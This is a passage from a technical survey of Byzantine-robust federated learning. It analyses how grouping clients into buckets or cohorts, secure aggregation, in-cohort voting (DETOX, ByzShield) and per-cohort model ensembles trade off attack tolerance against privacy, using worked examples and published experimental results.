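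A stronger attack did much more damage with fewer attackers. Five malicious clients joined twenty honest ones, and in each round they chose among four forged messages after testing them on the server's actual combination of pairing and geometric median. Accuracy fell from 88.1% to 36.5%, even though at most five of the 13 inputs were contaminated in any round, well within what a median can withstand. With plain averaging of the same buckets, accuracy fell further, from 88.7% to 10.0%. Under the milder attacks, plain averaging had matched or beaten the geometric median in all twelve comparisons, so such attacks are a poor test of how much grouping reduces tolerance.

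### When the price is worth paying

Bucketing's guarantee assumes that $\delta m$ stays below the robust rule's limit, so a failure beyond that limit doesn't contradict the guarantee. For a median over pairs of clients, this means that fewer than 25% of clients can be malicious, and the experiments with 17 and 20 clients closely match that threshold.

A large system loses slightly less tolerance, because the number of contaminated buckets stays close to its average. With 1,000 clients, 270 of them malicious, random pairing contaminates about 234 of the 500 buckets, and fewer than one shuffle in a thousand contaminates half. The practical limit for keeping most buckets clean is then closer to 29% malicious clients.

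If an operator expects 1% of clients to be malicious, pairing sacrifices very little tolerance, since at most 2% of the server's inputs are contaminated. Pairing can help a lot when clients' data differ widely, as in Karimireddy and colleagues' tests with pairs. At 20% malicious clients, pairing leaves almost no margin, and mixing is safer if the server has the resources for it.

Mixing takes more computation than bucketing because the server has to compare every pair of updates across all parameters. This is 136 comparisons for 17 clients and about 50 million for 10,000. Bucketing needs only a shuffle and some averages, and it leaves the robust rule with fewer inputs to process. González and colleagues include both methods in their software library, which scores a defence by its accuracy under the most damaging of the attacks tested.

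Mixing also requires the server to see individual updates. Under secure aggregation, the server could mix cohort averages instead, but each attacker would already have contaminated its cohort's average.

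## What can the server check when secure aggregation shows it only cohort sums?

If the server sees only a single sum over all clients, it can at most discard a round that looks odd. Cohort sums give it several inputs to compare, but they provide less privacy because each client's update is combined with fewer others.

### Privacy against tolerance

Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in *FedGT*, treat ordinary federated learning and full secure aggregation as two ends of one scale. In between, the earlier condition for a median over cohorts to be safe under every assignment, $f < n/(2m)$, is the same as

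$$f \cdot m < \frac n2 .$$

Doubling the number of clients in each sum therefore halves the number of attackers that the server can withstand.

Small cohorts are also more vulnerable to collusion. If all but one member of a cohort reveal their updates to the server, it can subtract those updates from the sum to recover the remaining one. The table shows both effects for 60 clients. The last column gives the expected number of honest clients whose updates a curious server can read in one round if 12 of the clients are malicious and help it.

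| Clients per cohort | Sums the server sees | Attackers a median always withstands | Honest clients exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 29 | 48 |
| 2 | 30 | 14 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 20 | 9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 12 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | under 0.001 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Even without collusion, a sum over three clients reveals a lot about their data. In the earlier example of a next-word model, anyone who read a phone's update could list the words its owner had typed. Anyone who reads a sum over three phones can still list nearly every word that any of the three owners typed, but can't tell who typed which.

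### SHARE

Velicheti and colleagues call their design SHARE, for Secure Hierarchical Robust Aggregation. One round works as follows:

1. Each client trains on its own data and computes one update.
2. The server assigns the clients at random to cohorts of equal size.
3. Within each cohort, every pair of clients agrees on a random seed and uses it to generate masks that cancel in the cohort's sum.
4. The server applies a robust rule to the cohort averages.
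5. The server repeats steps 2 to 4 several times with new random cohorts but the same updates. It averages the results and adds them to the model.

If the server forms cohorts $R$ times within a round, each client exchanges seeds with only $m-1$ others each time but has to upload its masked update $R$ times. With 60 clients, cohorts of three and $R = 10$, a client agrees on 20 seeds instead of 59 and sends ten model-sized messages instead of one.

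The server can use any robust rule in step 4. If it takes a plain average instead, the result is the same as ordinary federated averaging, because each set of sums includes every client exactly once.

A lemma shows that if a rule withstands $q_0$ malicious inputs when it sees all $n$ updates, SHARE with that rule withstands only $q_0/m$ malicious clients. The proof uses the worst case, where every attacker is in a different cohort.

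### Twelve attackers among sixty clients

In their image classifier test, Velicheti and colleagues used CIFAR-10 photographs and 60 clients in cohorts of three. The 12 malicious clients replaced each label $y$ with $9-y$ and then trained normally. Training diverged with no defence but converged with either the trimmed mean or Krum.

The lemma doesn't account for this. Velicheti and colleagues said the trimmed mean tolerates 40 bad inputs out of 60, but 40 is the total number of values it removes, 20 from each end. The definition they rely on, from *SLSGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019), drops $b$ values from each end, and the convergence proof in that paper allows at most $b$ bad inputs. The tolerance is therefore 20, and the lemma gives six malicious clients instead of 13.

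When 12 attackers are assigned to 20 cohorts at random, they contaminate six or fewer cohorts in less than one assignment in 2,000. Krum tolerates at most eight contaminated cohort sums out of 20, and about 9% of assignments stay within that limit. Even a median would lack a clean majority in 66% of assignments.

The attack's mildness remains the more likely explanation. The attackers contaminate 9.9 cohorts on average. Of these, 7.9 contain one attacker and two honest clients, and only about two have a malicious majority. The attack still ruined undefended training, but the trimmed mean only had to remove the most extreme averages and could tolerate some diluted ones among the rest.

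An attacker free to send any update would not be diluted in this way. Velicheti and colleagues tested a stronger attack, in which the malicious clients sent their own average update multiplied by −1 or −10, but they used only three attackers against the trimmed mean and Krum. Those three can contaminate at most three of 20 cohorts, which is within the corrected limit. No experiment in the paper therefore shows that cohorts of three withstand 12 attackers who coordinate a strong attack.

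### When repeated grouping helps

Removing a contaminated cohort also removes its honest members. By regrouping the same updates, the server gives those clients another chance to land in a clean cohort. An honest client shares a cohort with at least one attacker in all $R$ groupings with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{\binom{n-f-1}{m-1}}{\binom{n-1}{m-1}}\right)^{R}.$$

With 60 clients, 12 attackers and random cohorts of three, the chance that an honest client has never been in a cohort free of attackers is 37% after one grouping, 5% after three and about one in 22,000 after ten. Larger cohorts require more groupings. With 100 clients, 20 attackers and cohorts of ten, an honest client has only a 12% chance of being in an attacker-free cohort in one grouping, and a 72% chance of being in at least one over ten groupings.

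This helps most if the server can recognise a clean cohort without comparing it with the others. Velicheti and colleagues used a filter called Zeno++, for which the server holds a small validation dataset. It accepts a cohort aggregate $v$ if

$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla f_s(x),\, v\rangle - \rho\,\lVert v\rVert^2 \ \ge\ -\eta\,\epsilon,$$

where $\nabla f_s(x)$ is the gradient of the current model's error on the validation data, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\rho$ and $\epsilon$ are small constants. The first term is large when the aggregate points in a direction that lowers the error, and the second penalises large aggregates. Since the filter judges each aggregate separately, it needs no clean majority. It can work with a single clean cohort.

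In tests where attackers reversed their updates and multiplied them by 10 or 100, one grouping was enough when cohorts were small and there were few attackers. With more attackers or larger cohorts, repeated grouping raised the final accuracy. The filter's validation data was a 5% sample of the training data, with equal numbers of examples for each label. A real server would have to get comparable data without collecting it from the clients whose privacy it must protect.

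Repeating the random grouping does not raise the share of contaminated cohorts that a median can tolerate, and it can make the result less reliable. In the earlier example of 100 clients, ten of them malicious, in cohorts of five, about 10% of random assignments contaminate half of the cohorts, which can break the median. If the server averages the medians from ten groupings, one broken median is enough to ruin the average, and the chance of at least one is about two thirds.

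With no attackers, repetition does help these rules by reducing the noise from grouping. In a test where each client had images from only two classes, Krum and the coordinate-wise median failed on single updates. They did better within SHARE, and improved further as $R$ increased.

### How overlapping sums reveal an update

Secure aggregation hides an update within one sum, but several sums that contain the same update can give it away. Suppose there are four clients and the server forms pairs three times, so that every client is paired once with every other. Among clients 1, 2 and 3, it learns

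$$u_1+u_2 = 1.8, \qquad u_1+u_3 = 2.0, \qquad u_2+u_3 = 2.2 .$$

Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third leaves $2u_1$, so

$$u_1 = \frac{1.8 + 2.0 - 2.2}{2} = 0.8 .$$

The server then finds $u_2 = 1.0$ and $u_3 = 1.2$, and can work out client 4's update from any sum that includes it. Using fresh masks in each grouping doesn't prevent this, because the server doesn't need to unmask any individual message.

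Xhemrishi and colleagues give an exact test for whether the group sums reveal a client's update. They represent each group as a row of zeros and ones, with a one for each member. The server can recover a client's update if some weighted combination of the rows has a single non-zero entry, at that client's position. More generally, if every non-zero combination has at least $r$ non-zero entries, the groups give the same privacy as secure aggregation over $r$ clients.

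Some overlaps do not weaken privacy by this test. In one example from the FedGT system, five clients form two groups, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 5}. Subtracting one sum from the other removes client 2 but leaves the other four mixed together, so the smallest combination still contains three clients. FedGT uses such overlaps to work out which clients are malicious, based on which group sums look bad. But if every group contains an attacker, it flags every client.

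SHARE's random groupings offer no such protection. Velicheti and colleagues note that the server needs at least $R = n/g$ groupings, or $m$, to identify every update. The true minimum is slightly higher, because the sums in each grouping add up to the same total. After the first grouping, each new one contributes at most $g-1$ independent equations, so recovering all $n$ updates takes

$$R \ \ge\ \frac{n-1}{g-1} .$$

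That is three groupings in the four-client example and four for 60 clients in cohorts of three. The experiments used $R = 10$ by default, which gives the server 200 sums for 60 unknown updates. With random cohorts, the server could almost certainly solve for every update.

At that setting, grouping still reduces SHARE's tolerance of adversarial clients by the full amount but preserves almost none of the privacy. A single grouping avoids the leak, and Velicheti and colleagues report that it often gave good results. Redrawing cohorts only between rounds is also safer, because each client's update changes every round.

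### Hidden subgroups and rounded sums

*SAFELearning* limits both what attackers know about the cohorts and what the server learns from their sums. Its backdoor test checks for unusual variation among subgroups, so attackers who knew the assignment could defeat it by shifting every subgroup equally. Without that knowledge, they have to rely on luck, and with 27 attackers and 27 subgroups of 37 clients, the chance that each subgroup receives exactly one attacker is about one in 29 billion.

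To make the assignment random, the server and every client first commit to secret random numbers, which fixes the numbers without revealing them. The server also commits to the number and arrangement of subgroups before it learns the clients' identities for the round. Each identity is a hash computed from all the other clients' contributions, so neither the server nor any client can choose which subgroup a client joins.

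Clients need their partners' public keys to compute shared masks, so two attackers who received the same honest client's key would know that they shared a subgroup. To prevent this, the server alters each key with a different random number for every pair, in a way that still lets both partners compute the same mask. Each client also exchanges masks with only a few neighbours instead of the whole subgroup.

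The second measure, partial disclosure, adds masks between subgroups that hide only the low-order bits of each subgroup's sum. The server can still read the high-order bits, much as if it saw 0.4 instead of 0.437. A heavily amplified backdoor stands out at that precision, but an attack that keeps its shift below the rounding step would not. The masks cancel when the server adds all the subgroup sums, so it still gets the exact total.

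*SAFELearning* argues that the rounded sums reveal no more about a client than the final model does, provided the hidden range is at least

$$2\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{m}}\right)\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed when someone guesses a client's parameters from the disclosed value. For subgroups of 37, that is only 2.7% of $\varepsilon$. The argument is also weaker than it sounds. It compares two upper bounds on the probability that the guess misses by more than $\varepsilon$, but privacy requires that guesses miss often, and an upper bound cannot guarantee that.

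### Checking the size of hidden updates

A server that sees only cohort sums can't check the size of each client's update, but cryptographic proofs can restore that check. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems that enforce a size limit on each update without revealing it. Like clipping before averaging, this limit bounds what each attacker can add to its cohort's average.

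The resources these checks need depend heavily on the system's design. In one comparison, using a model with 818,000 parameters, RoFL, which uses one server, took 4,742 seconds and 11.4 GB, while ELSA, which uses two, took 18 seconds and 18.1 GB. The multi-server system proposed in the same paper took about one second and 16 MB. A size limit still lets through harmful updates of ordinary size, so the server also needs a robust aggregation rule.

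Any unverified value that clients send alongside their masked updates can undo the benefit of separate cohorts. In *CQSA*, each client reports the size of its largest parameter, and all clients scale their updates by the largest reported value. One attacker could report an enormous value and shrink every honest client's signal until it was indistinguishable from measurement noise. This would damage every cohort, even though the attacker's update entered only one.

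### Robust rules on individual updates under encryption

Some recent protocols compute a robust rule over all $n$ individual updates without revealing them, so a malicious client contributes one bad input out of $n$ instead of one bad cohort average out of $n/m$.

*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) does this for nearest neighbour mixing followed by a robust rule. It keeps the updates, their mixtures and each client's neighbours private, and it achieves the same error bound as mixing on visible updates. If $z$ clients collude to uncover other clients' data, the protocol requires

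$$n > \max\{3f,\ 2(z+f)\}.$$

With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, it can withstand up to 39 such colluders. With 30 malicious clients, it can withstand 19.

Kasyap and colleagues instead use two or more servers that can decrypt only together. Clients multiply their updates by a common secret number $r$ and then encrypt them. The servers compute distances or differences between the encrypted updates and jointly decrypt the results. Since $r$ scales all distances equally, Krum still selects the same update. For the trimmed mean, the servers can likewise sort the values using the signs of their differences.

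They state that updates stay private as long as one server is honest, but the decrypted values reveal more than a sum would. For the trimmed mean, the servers learn $r(u_i-u_j)$ for pairs of clients. If two clients told a server their updates, it could calculate $r$ and work out the other clients' updates. The security analysis covers dishonest servers, but a server could realistically collude with clients when some of them are already malicious.

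*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has no central server and finds a median by counting. In each step, every client answers 1 if its value is no larger than a public number, and 0 otherwise. The total shows which side of that number the median is on, and the next step halves the remaining range.

In the example with nine clients, suppose the range is −64 to 64. Only the attacker's −53 is at or below 0, so the median is above 0. All nine values are below 32, so the median is too. Six of the nine are at or below 1, so the median is at most 1. After eleven steps, the range has narrowed to 0.94 to 1, and the output is 0.97, close to the true median of 1.0. An attacker can lie at every step but can change each count by only one.

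To keep the answers private, each client splits its 0 or 1 into random-looking pieces and sends one to each member of a small committee. The members add up the pieces they receive without learning anyone's answer. They also check that each hidden answer $b$ satisfies $b(1-b)=0$, which is true only for 0 and 1. Committees pass their subtotals up a tree, and the top committee adds a little random noise before revealing the count. These committees resemble cohorts in structure, but one false answer changes a committee's subtotal by at most 1, while one unbounded update can move a cohort average by any amount.

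The limits and reported communication costs differ widely:

| Method | Malicious clients it can withstand | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Median over sums of five clients | under 10% | one masked update per client |
| Kasyap and colleagues, Krum | just under 50% | 26 GB for 200 clients and 100,000 parameters |
| Kasyap and colleagues, trimmed mean | just under 50% | 5.9 GB for the same setting |
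| *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, with Krum | under 33% | grows with $n^2$ times the number of parameters, for each client |
| Touat and colleagues | under 25% | up to 392 GB per client for 1,000 clients and 1.99 TB for a million, for a single parameter |

In Kasyap and colleagues' system, the computation for Krum and the trimmed mean grows with the square of the number of clients, because both rules compare updates in pairs. The system also supports FLTrust, which compares each update only with a reference that the server computes from a small trusted dataset. FLTrust needed just 0.53 GB for 200 clients, but it again requires the server to hold data.

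Giskard's figures are for the busiest client, with ten counting steps and 10% malicious clients. Touat and colleagues emphasise that this client's traffic grows slowly, about fivefold for a network a thousand times larger. With a million clients, 1% of them malicious, the busiest client sends and receives 722 times less than it would if one committee did all the work. At a bandwidth of one gigabit per second, though, 392 GB takes almost an hour to transfer, and traffic is proportional to the number of parameters. Even a model with 100,000 parameters is far from practical at these rates.

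Giskard's 25% limit on adversarial clients comes from its committees, since a median tolerates bad inputs until they make up half of the total. Taking a median over sums of two clients' updates gives the same limit with a tiny fraction of the overhead, but the server then sees each client's update combined with only one other.

The median also handles heterogeneous data poorly, even when it is computed over individual updates. Touat and colleagues tested the rule without encryption on handwritten digits, with 25 malicious clients out of 100. Against the "Fall of Empires" attack, it reached 96% accuracy when clients' data differed moderately, but only 18% when about half of the clients had at least three quarters of their images from one digit. A more elaborate filtering rule reached 97% in the second case, but Touat and colleagues consider its repeated calculations too computationally demanding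 to run under encryption.

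## Can a cohort filter out its own attackers before reporting?

One attacker can contaminate a cohort that averages its members' updates. If the cohort reported a median or the result of a vote instead, attackers would have to make up a majority of its members to control the outcome.

### One attacker or three

Call a cohort lost if its attackers can set its output to any value. A cohort that averages is lost with one attacker, and a cohort of five that takes a median is lost with three. For an odd cohort size $m$ and a large population, random assignment gives attackers a majority of a cohort with probability

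$$\sum_{i=(m+1)/2}^{m}\binom{m}{i}\,\delta^i(1-\delta)^{m-i}.$$

The table compares the two kinds of cohort for $m = 5$.

| Malicious clients ($\delta$) | Cohorts lost with averaging | Cohorts lost with a median or vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 41% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 40% | 92% | 32% |

Averaging makes the share of bad inputs larger than the share of malicious clients, while a median makes it smaller as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Larger cohorts strengthen both effects. With 10% malicious clients, increasing cohort size from three to nine raises the share of bad inputs from 27% to 61% with averaging, but lowers it from 2.8% to 0.09% with a median.

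### DETOX

Rajput, Charles and colleagues (2019), in *DETOX*, used this effect to protect training in a data centre, where one server owns all the data and many machines compute gradients for it. Their method works as follows:

1. Before training, the server divides the $n$ machines at random into groups of $m$, where $m$ is odd. The groups stay the same throughout.
2. In each round, the server draws a batch of training examples and splits it into $n/m$ parts, one per group. Every machine in a group receives the same part.
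3. Each machine computes the gradient on its part. Honest machines in the same group send back identical vectors.
4. For each group, the server keeps the vector that more than half of the machines sent. If there is no such vector, it uses zero.
5. The server divides these winning vectors, or votes, into larger sets and averages each set. It then applies a robust rule, such as the geometric median, to the averages.

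The last step is a median-of-means, but most of the attackers' vectors never reach it. Rajput and colleagues prove that for groups of at least five, at least two groups and $\delta < 1/40$, the expected number of bad votes is at most

$$\frac{2f}{m}\,\big(40\,\delta(1-\delta)\big)^{(m-1)/2}.$$

As the group size $m$ grows, the number of votes falls in proportion to $1/m$, while the bound on bad votes falls exponentially. If $\delta$ is at most 1/80 and each group has at least $3 + 2\log_2 f$ machines, where $f$ is the number of attackers, the expected number of bad votes is at most one. For 1,000 attackers, groups of 23 are large enough, but 23 machines must then compute each gradient.

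The bound is very loose, and Rajput and colleagues say they did not try to optimise its constants. With 1,000 machines, ten of them malicious, and groups of five, the upper bound on the expected number of bad votes is 0.63. The exact expected number is 0.0014, so about one random grouping in 700 would produce a bad vote.

They also bound the error of the final result. With the geometric median, the error is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\ln(1/p)/b}$ with probability at least $1-2p$, where $b$ is the number of examples in a batch and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single example's gradient. Neither the number of attackers nor machines appears in this bound, but the proof uses $128\ln(1/p)$ sets of votes, or about 590 for $p = 1\%$. With ten attackers and groups of 11, that requires about 6,500 machines.

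### Forty-five machines, five attackers

Rajput and colleagues ran their main experiments on a much smaller scale, training image classifiers on 45 machines in groups of three, with five malicious machines. The malicious share was 11%, well above the main theorem's 2.5% limit. A separate lemma for groups of three has no such limit and puts the average number of bad votes at no more than 0.70.

The next table gives accuracy in percent under the "A Little Is Enough" attack. Multi-Krum is the variant of Krum that averages several selected updates.

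| Robust rule | CIFAR-10, rule alone | CIFAR-10, with voting | CIFAR-100, rule alone | CIFAR-100, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 45.2 | 80.3 | 17.2 | 43.0 |
| Bulyan | 42.6 | 76.8 | 11.1 | 46.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.7 | 86.2 | 8.6 | 59.5 |

Voting raised accuracy by 26 to 51 percentage points, partly because attackers rarely won a group's vote. Five attackers placed at random among 15 groups of three win 0.43 votes on average. They win none in 60% of groupings and two, the maximum, in only 3%. If each group had averaged its gradients instead, attackers would have contaminated 4.6 of the 15 inputs on average.

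Part of the gain may come from the extra computation, though, because each vote was based on 96 examples, while each machine in the ungrouped runs used 32. The honest votes were therefore less spread out, which leaves less room for an attack that hides within that spread.

To compute the median under this attack, the server split the 15 votes into three sets of five, averaged each set, and took the median of the three averages. This method withstands only one bad set, so two bad votes in different sets would have given the attackers control. The good result depended on a favourable grouping, although most groupings are favourable.

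Every rule worked against reversed gradients, a weaker attack, with or without voting. Voting still saved time because the slow robust rules had fewer vectors to process. Rounds were up to three times faster, and the median reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a fifth of the time.

Rajput and colleagues also tried signSGD, in which machines send only the sign of each parameter's gradient and the server takes a majority vote for each parameter. When attackers always sent −1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 34.9%, and adding the group vote raised it to 78.8%.

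A simulation tested the method at a much larger scale, with 220,000 machines in groups of 11 estimating an average. About 20,000 machines, or 9%, were malicious. The binomial formula predicts that the malicious machines win only 3.4 of the 20,000 group votes. Voting reduced the error of both the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median.

### Why clients can't vote on whole updates

Counting identical vectors works only if honest members compute the same vector. In federated learning, each client has its own data, so no two honest updates match. An honest cohort would then have no majority vector, and DETOX's rule would return zero. Only cohorts where a majority of members were attackers sending the same vector would produce a non-zero output.

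A vote that doesn't require a majority is worse. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020), another defence for data centres, selects the vector that occurs most often. Federated clients have different data, so honest clients send different vectors, and two attackers in a cohort of five could win by sending the same one. With 10% malicious clients, 8% of such cohorts contain at least two. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy suggest treating nearly identical vectors as equal if machines round numbers differently, but differences in clients' data change the vectors far more than rounding does.

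Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that the server has to own the data, and they name a version for federated learning as future work. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) states the same limit for its own method. The method gives every possible group of $m$ machines a separate part of the batch, so each machine shares work with every other. Honest machines always agree on shared work, so the server can flag any machine that disagrees with more others than there are attackers. Federated clients hold different data, so even honest ones would disagree and the test would flag everyone.

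Clients with different data can still vote on signs. In *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026), each device sends one bit per parameter, and a cluster of devices reports only the majority sign. Revealing the sum of the signs would show how close the vote was, so the devices hold the sum in encoded pieces and use a polynomial to compute the majority from it. For five devices, the sum can only be −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 or 5, and a polynomial of degree five or less can turn the negative values into −1 and the positive ones into +1.

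A sign vote ignores the size of each update. If four clients' updates would lower a parameter by 0.1 and the fifth's would raise it by 10, the vote is to lower it, although the average is +1.92. This protects against a malicious fifth client but also overrides an honest one with unusual data.

### What a median inside the cohort loses

A median keeps some information about the size of the updates and doesn't require them to be identical. But it does require comparing the members' updates, either on a trusted machine such as an edge server or through a cryptographic protocol such as those that compute medians under encryption.

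The median's main drawback is that it can't distinguish attackers from an honest minority. Suppose 30% of honest clients have photographs of a rare animal and their updates raise some parameter by 1, while the other clients' updates leave it unchanged. The average update is 0.3. A random cohort of five reports a median of 1 only if at least three members have such photographs, which happens 16% of the time, the same as in the first table for 30% malicious clients. If the server then takes the median of five cohorts' reports, the result is 1 in only about 3% of rounds and 0 in the rest.

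If the cohorts average instead, the median of the five averages is 0.2 or 0.4, close to the true average, in 93% of rounds. Taking a median inside each cohort removes the mixing that makes bucketing useful on heterogeneous data.

The geometric median has a related problem. *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns that when honest updates form several clusters, the median can fall between them and match no client's direction, which slows training. Plain averaging avoids both problems when there are no attackers. However, heterogeneous data still slowed learning for every method tested in *FedRAD* (2021), which combines clients' models through their predictions.

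Heterogeneity also lets attackers influence a cohort without a majority. Suppose half of the honest clients hold +1 and half hold −1. In a cohort of one attacker and four honest clients, the honest clients split evenly 37.5% of the time, and the attacker can then set the median to any value between −1 and +1. The mimic attack of Karimireddy and colleagues exploits such near-even splits across a whole round, and they are more common in small cohorts.

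Even when clients have similar data, a minority of attackers can bias the result. If honest values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, one attacker who sends a huge value to a cohort of five shifts the expected median by $0.30\sigma$. Two attackers shift it by $0.85\sigma$, because the median is then the highest of the three honest values. The attackers don't control the median in either case, but combining cohorts doesn't remove the bias if many of them are shifted in the same direction.

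### When attackers choose their places

Filtering inside cohorts works well under random assignment because attackers seldom form a majority in a cohort by chance. Attackers who can choose their cohorts can defeat the filter with far fewer clients.

With 25 clients, it takes 13 attackers to control the median of all the updates. If the clients are split into five cohorts of five, each cohort reports its median, and the server takes the median of those, nine attackers are enough, with three in each of three cohorts. If each cohort reports its average instead, three attackers are enough, with one in each of three cohorts.

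| Inside each cohort | Across cohorts | Fewest attackers needed | Their best placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | Median | 13 (52%) | Any |
| Median | Median | 9 (36%) | Three in each of three cohorts |
| Average | Median | 3 (12%) | One in each of three cohorts |
| Median | Average | 3 (12%) | Three in one cohort |
| Average | Average | 1 (4%) | Any |

The number of attackers needed is the number needed at one level multiplied by the number needed at the other. An average at either level contributes a factor of one, so if only one level uses a robust rule, three attackers are enough to compromise the system.

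When clients are assigned to cohorts at random, nine attackers land in the arrangement that defeats two levels of medians in only about one assignment in 200. Five attackers can't defeat two levels of medians in any arrangement, and they take over an average of only 0.2 cohorts out of five. If each cohort averages its inputs instead, the same five attackers contaminate 3.5 cohorts on average, and in 95% of assignments they contaminate at least three, which defeats the median across cohorts.

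The same reasoning applies to any odd cohort size. Each lost cohort needs at least $(m+1)/2$ attackers, so the share of lost cohorts satisfies

$$\frac{K}{g} \le \frac{2m}{m+1}\,\delta .$$

In the worst case, filtering inside cohorts multiplies the malicious share by a little less than two, while averaging multiplies it by the cohort size $m$. With many cohorts of five, a median across cohorts withstands just under 30% malicious clients in any arrangement if the cohorts filter, and just under 10% if they average. Under random assignment, the limits rise to about 50% with filtering and 13% with averaging, because attackers can't choose their cohorts.

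Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy tested the worst case on DETOX with 25 machines in five groups, training a classifier on CIFAR-10. Nine attackers, placed three to a group, controlled three of the five group votes. They only reversed their gradients, an attack that every method had withstood in Rajput and colleagues' tests. Even so, accuracy stayed at 10%, the level of random guessing. With three attackers in one group, 20% of the votes were bad, compared with 12% of the inputs without grouping, and the ungrouped median trained a more accurate model.

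An earlier system, DRACO, uses groups of at least $2f+1$ machines, where $f$ is the number of attackers, so attackers can never be a majority in any group, however they are distributed. With five attackers, each group needs at least 11 machines, and every gradient is computed at least 11 times. DETOX avoids most of this computation but relies on attackers not choosing their groups. Its groups also stay fixed, so anyone who learns them and can compromise particular machines can exploit them throughout training.

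ByzShield keeps the fivefold repetition but gives each machine five different parts of the batch, with a different set of partners for each, so attackers who share one part are spread out across the others. In the worst case, three attackers corrupt 4% of the 25 votes and five corrupt 8%, compared with 20% in DETOX for both. Nine attackers corrupt 36%, the same as without grouping. Under one attack, training took 10.8 hours, compared with 4 for DETOX and 3.1 for a median without repetition. Like DETOX, ByzShield works only if the server distributes the data.

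### Each further level halves the limit

Statisticians met the same problem when computing medians of very long data streams. Rousseeuw and Bassett proposed the remedian in 1990 to do this with little memory. It replaces every $b$ values with their median and passes that median to the next level, which does the same. With $k$ levels, it can process $b^k$ values while storing only $kb$. For example, three levels with $b = 101$ can process more than a million values while storing only 303.

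A remedian with two levels of five is the same calculation as the 25-client example with medians at both levels. Its breakdown point, which Labo (2024), in *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians*, derives by the same argument, is

$$\left(\frac{\lceil b/2\rceil}{b}\right)^k .$$

For $b = 5$ and $k = 2$ this is 9/25, or 36%. As groups grow, the fraction in brackets approaches one half, so two levels approach a limit of one quarter, three levels one eighth, and so on. Labo also gives the version for groups of different sizes, in which each level contributes its own fraction. For $g$ cohorts of $m$ clients, the breakdown point is

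$$\frac{\lceil m/2\rceil}{m}\cdot\frac{\lceil g/2\rceil}{g}.$$

With a fixed number of clients, a few levels of large groups are much safer than many levels of small ones. The table shows this for 729 clients.

| Arrangement | Levels of medians | Fewest attackers needed | Share of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 1 | 365 | 50% |
| Groups of 27 | 2 | 196 | 27% |
| Groups of 9 | 3 | 125 | 17% |
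| Groups of 3 | 6 | 64 | 9% |

Each level of medians also reduces precision, even without attackers. For normally distributed data and large groups, Labo shows that a median is $2/\pi$, or 64%, as efficient as an average, and that each further level multiplies the efficiency by $2/\pi$. Two levels of medians therefore need about 2.5 times as many clients as an average for the same precision, and three levels need almost four times as many.

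These losses come from taking medians of medians, not from using a tree. The committees in Giskard, the system of Touat and colleagues, also form a tree, but they send up counts instead of medians. Summing counts loses nothing from one level to the next, so adding levels doesn't lower Giskard's limit of one quarter.

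## What if each cohort trains its own model and the models vote?

In the designs so far, the server merges the cohorts' results into one shared model after every round. An attacker who shifts that model slightly in one round can shift it again in the next, and every honest client continues training from the altered version. The server can instead have each cohort train its own model from start to finish. To make a prediction, the server runs all the models and takes the label with the most votes.

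Levine and Feizi used this idea for ordinary training on one dataset in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). They split the training examples into disjoint parts and trained one classifier on each, so a poisoned example could change only one vote. In federated learning, a malicious client can poison all its examples and send any update it likes, so the split has to be by client.

### Voting over random subsets of clients

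Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) introduced the federated version in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*. The server draws many random subsets of $m$ clients and can use any federated algorithm to train a model on each. A client can belong to several subsets.

For a given input, let $p_y$ be the share of models that choose the winning label $y$ when nobody is malicious, and $p_z$ the share that choose the runner-up $z$. In the worst case, every model from a contaminated subset switches from $y$ to $z$. The winner then loses as large a share as the runner-up gains, so the prediction stands if

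$$p_y - p_z > 2\left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-f}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the contamination formula for random cohorts. If the vote is unanimous, the prediction does not change as long as fewer than half of the subsets are contaminated.

Computing the exact shares would require training a model on every possible subset of clients, and 100 clients form 17 trillion subsets of ten. Cao, Jia and Gong instead train a few hundred models and compute a lower confidence bound on $p_y$. They assume all remaining votes go to the runner-up, and they set the confidence level so that all the guarantees for a test set hold at once with 99.9% probability.

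They measure certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the vote labels correctly with a guarantee that covers at least $f$ malicious clients. No attack by $f$ clients can push test accuracy below this figure. A single model trained by plain averaging has a certified accuracy of zero as soon as one client is malicious.

With 1,000 clients and 500 subsets of ten, certified accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) was 88% with 20 malicious clients and reached zero at 61. The formula predicts this limit, because even if all 500 models agree, the confidence bound on $p_y$ is only 96.8%, and the inequality then first fails at 61 malicious clients. With a model for every possible subset, a unanimous vote would withstand 66.

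A second test used motion data from the phones of 30 people. Thirty clients form only 435 pairs, so the server could train a model for each pair and did not have to estimate the vote. Certified accuracy fell to zero at nine attackers, who contaminate 225 of the 435 pairs, just over half.

### Disjoint cohorts

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) kept the sampled subsets as one variant and added another with disjoint cohorts. The server hashes each client's user ID to get a cohort number. The ID stays fixed after registration, so a client can't move to another cohort. The server also fixes the random seed for training, so a clean cohort produces exactly the same model whether or not other cohorts contain attackers.

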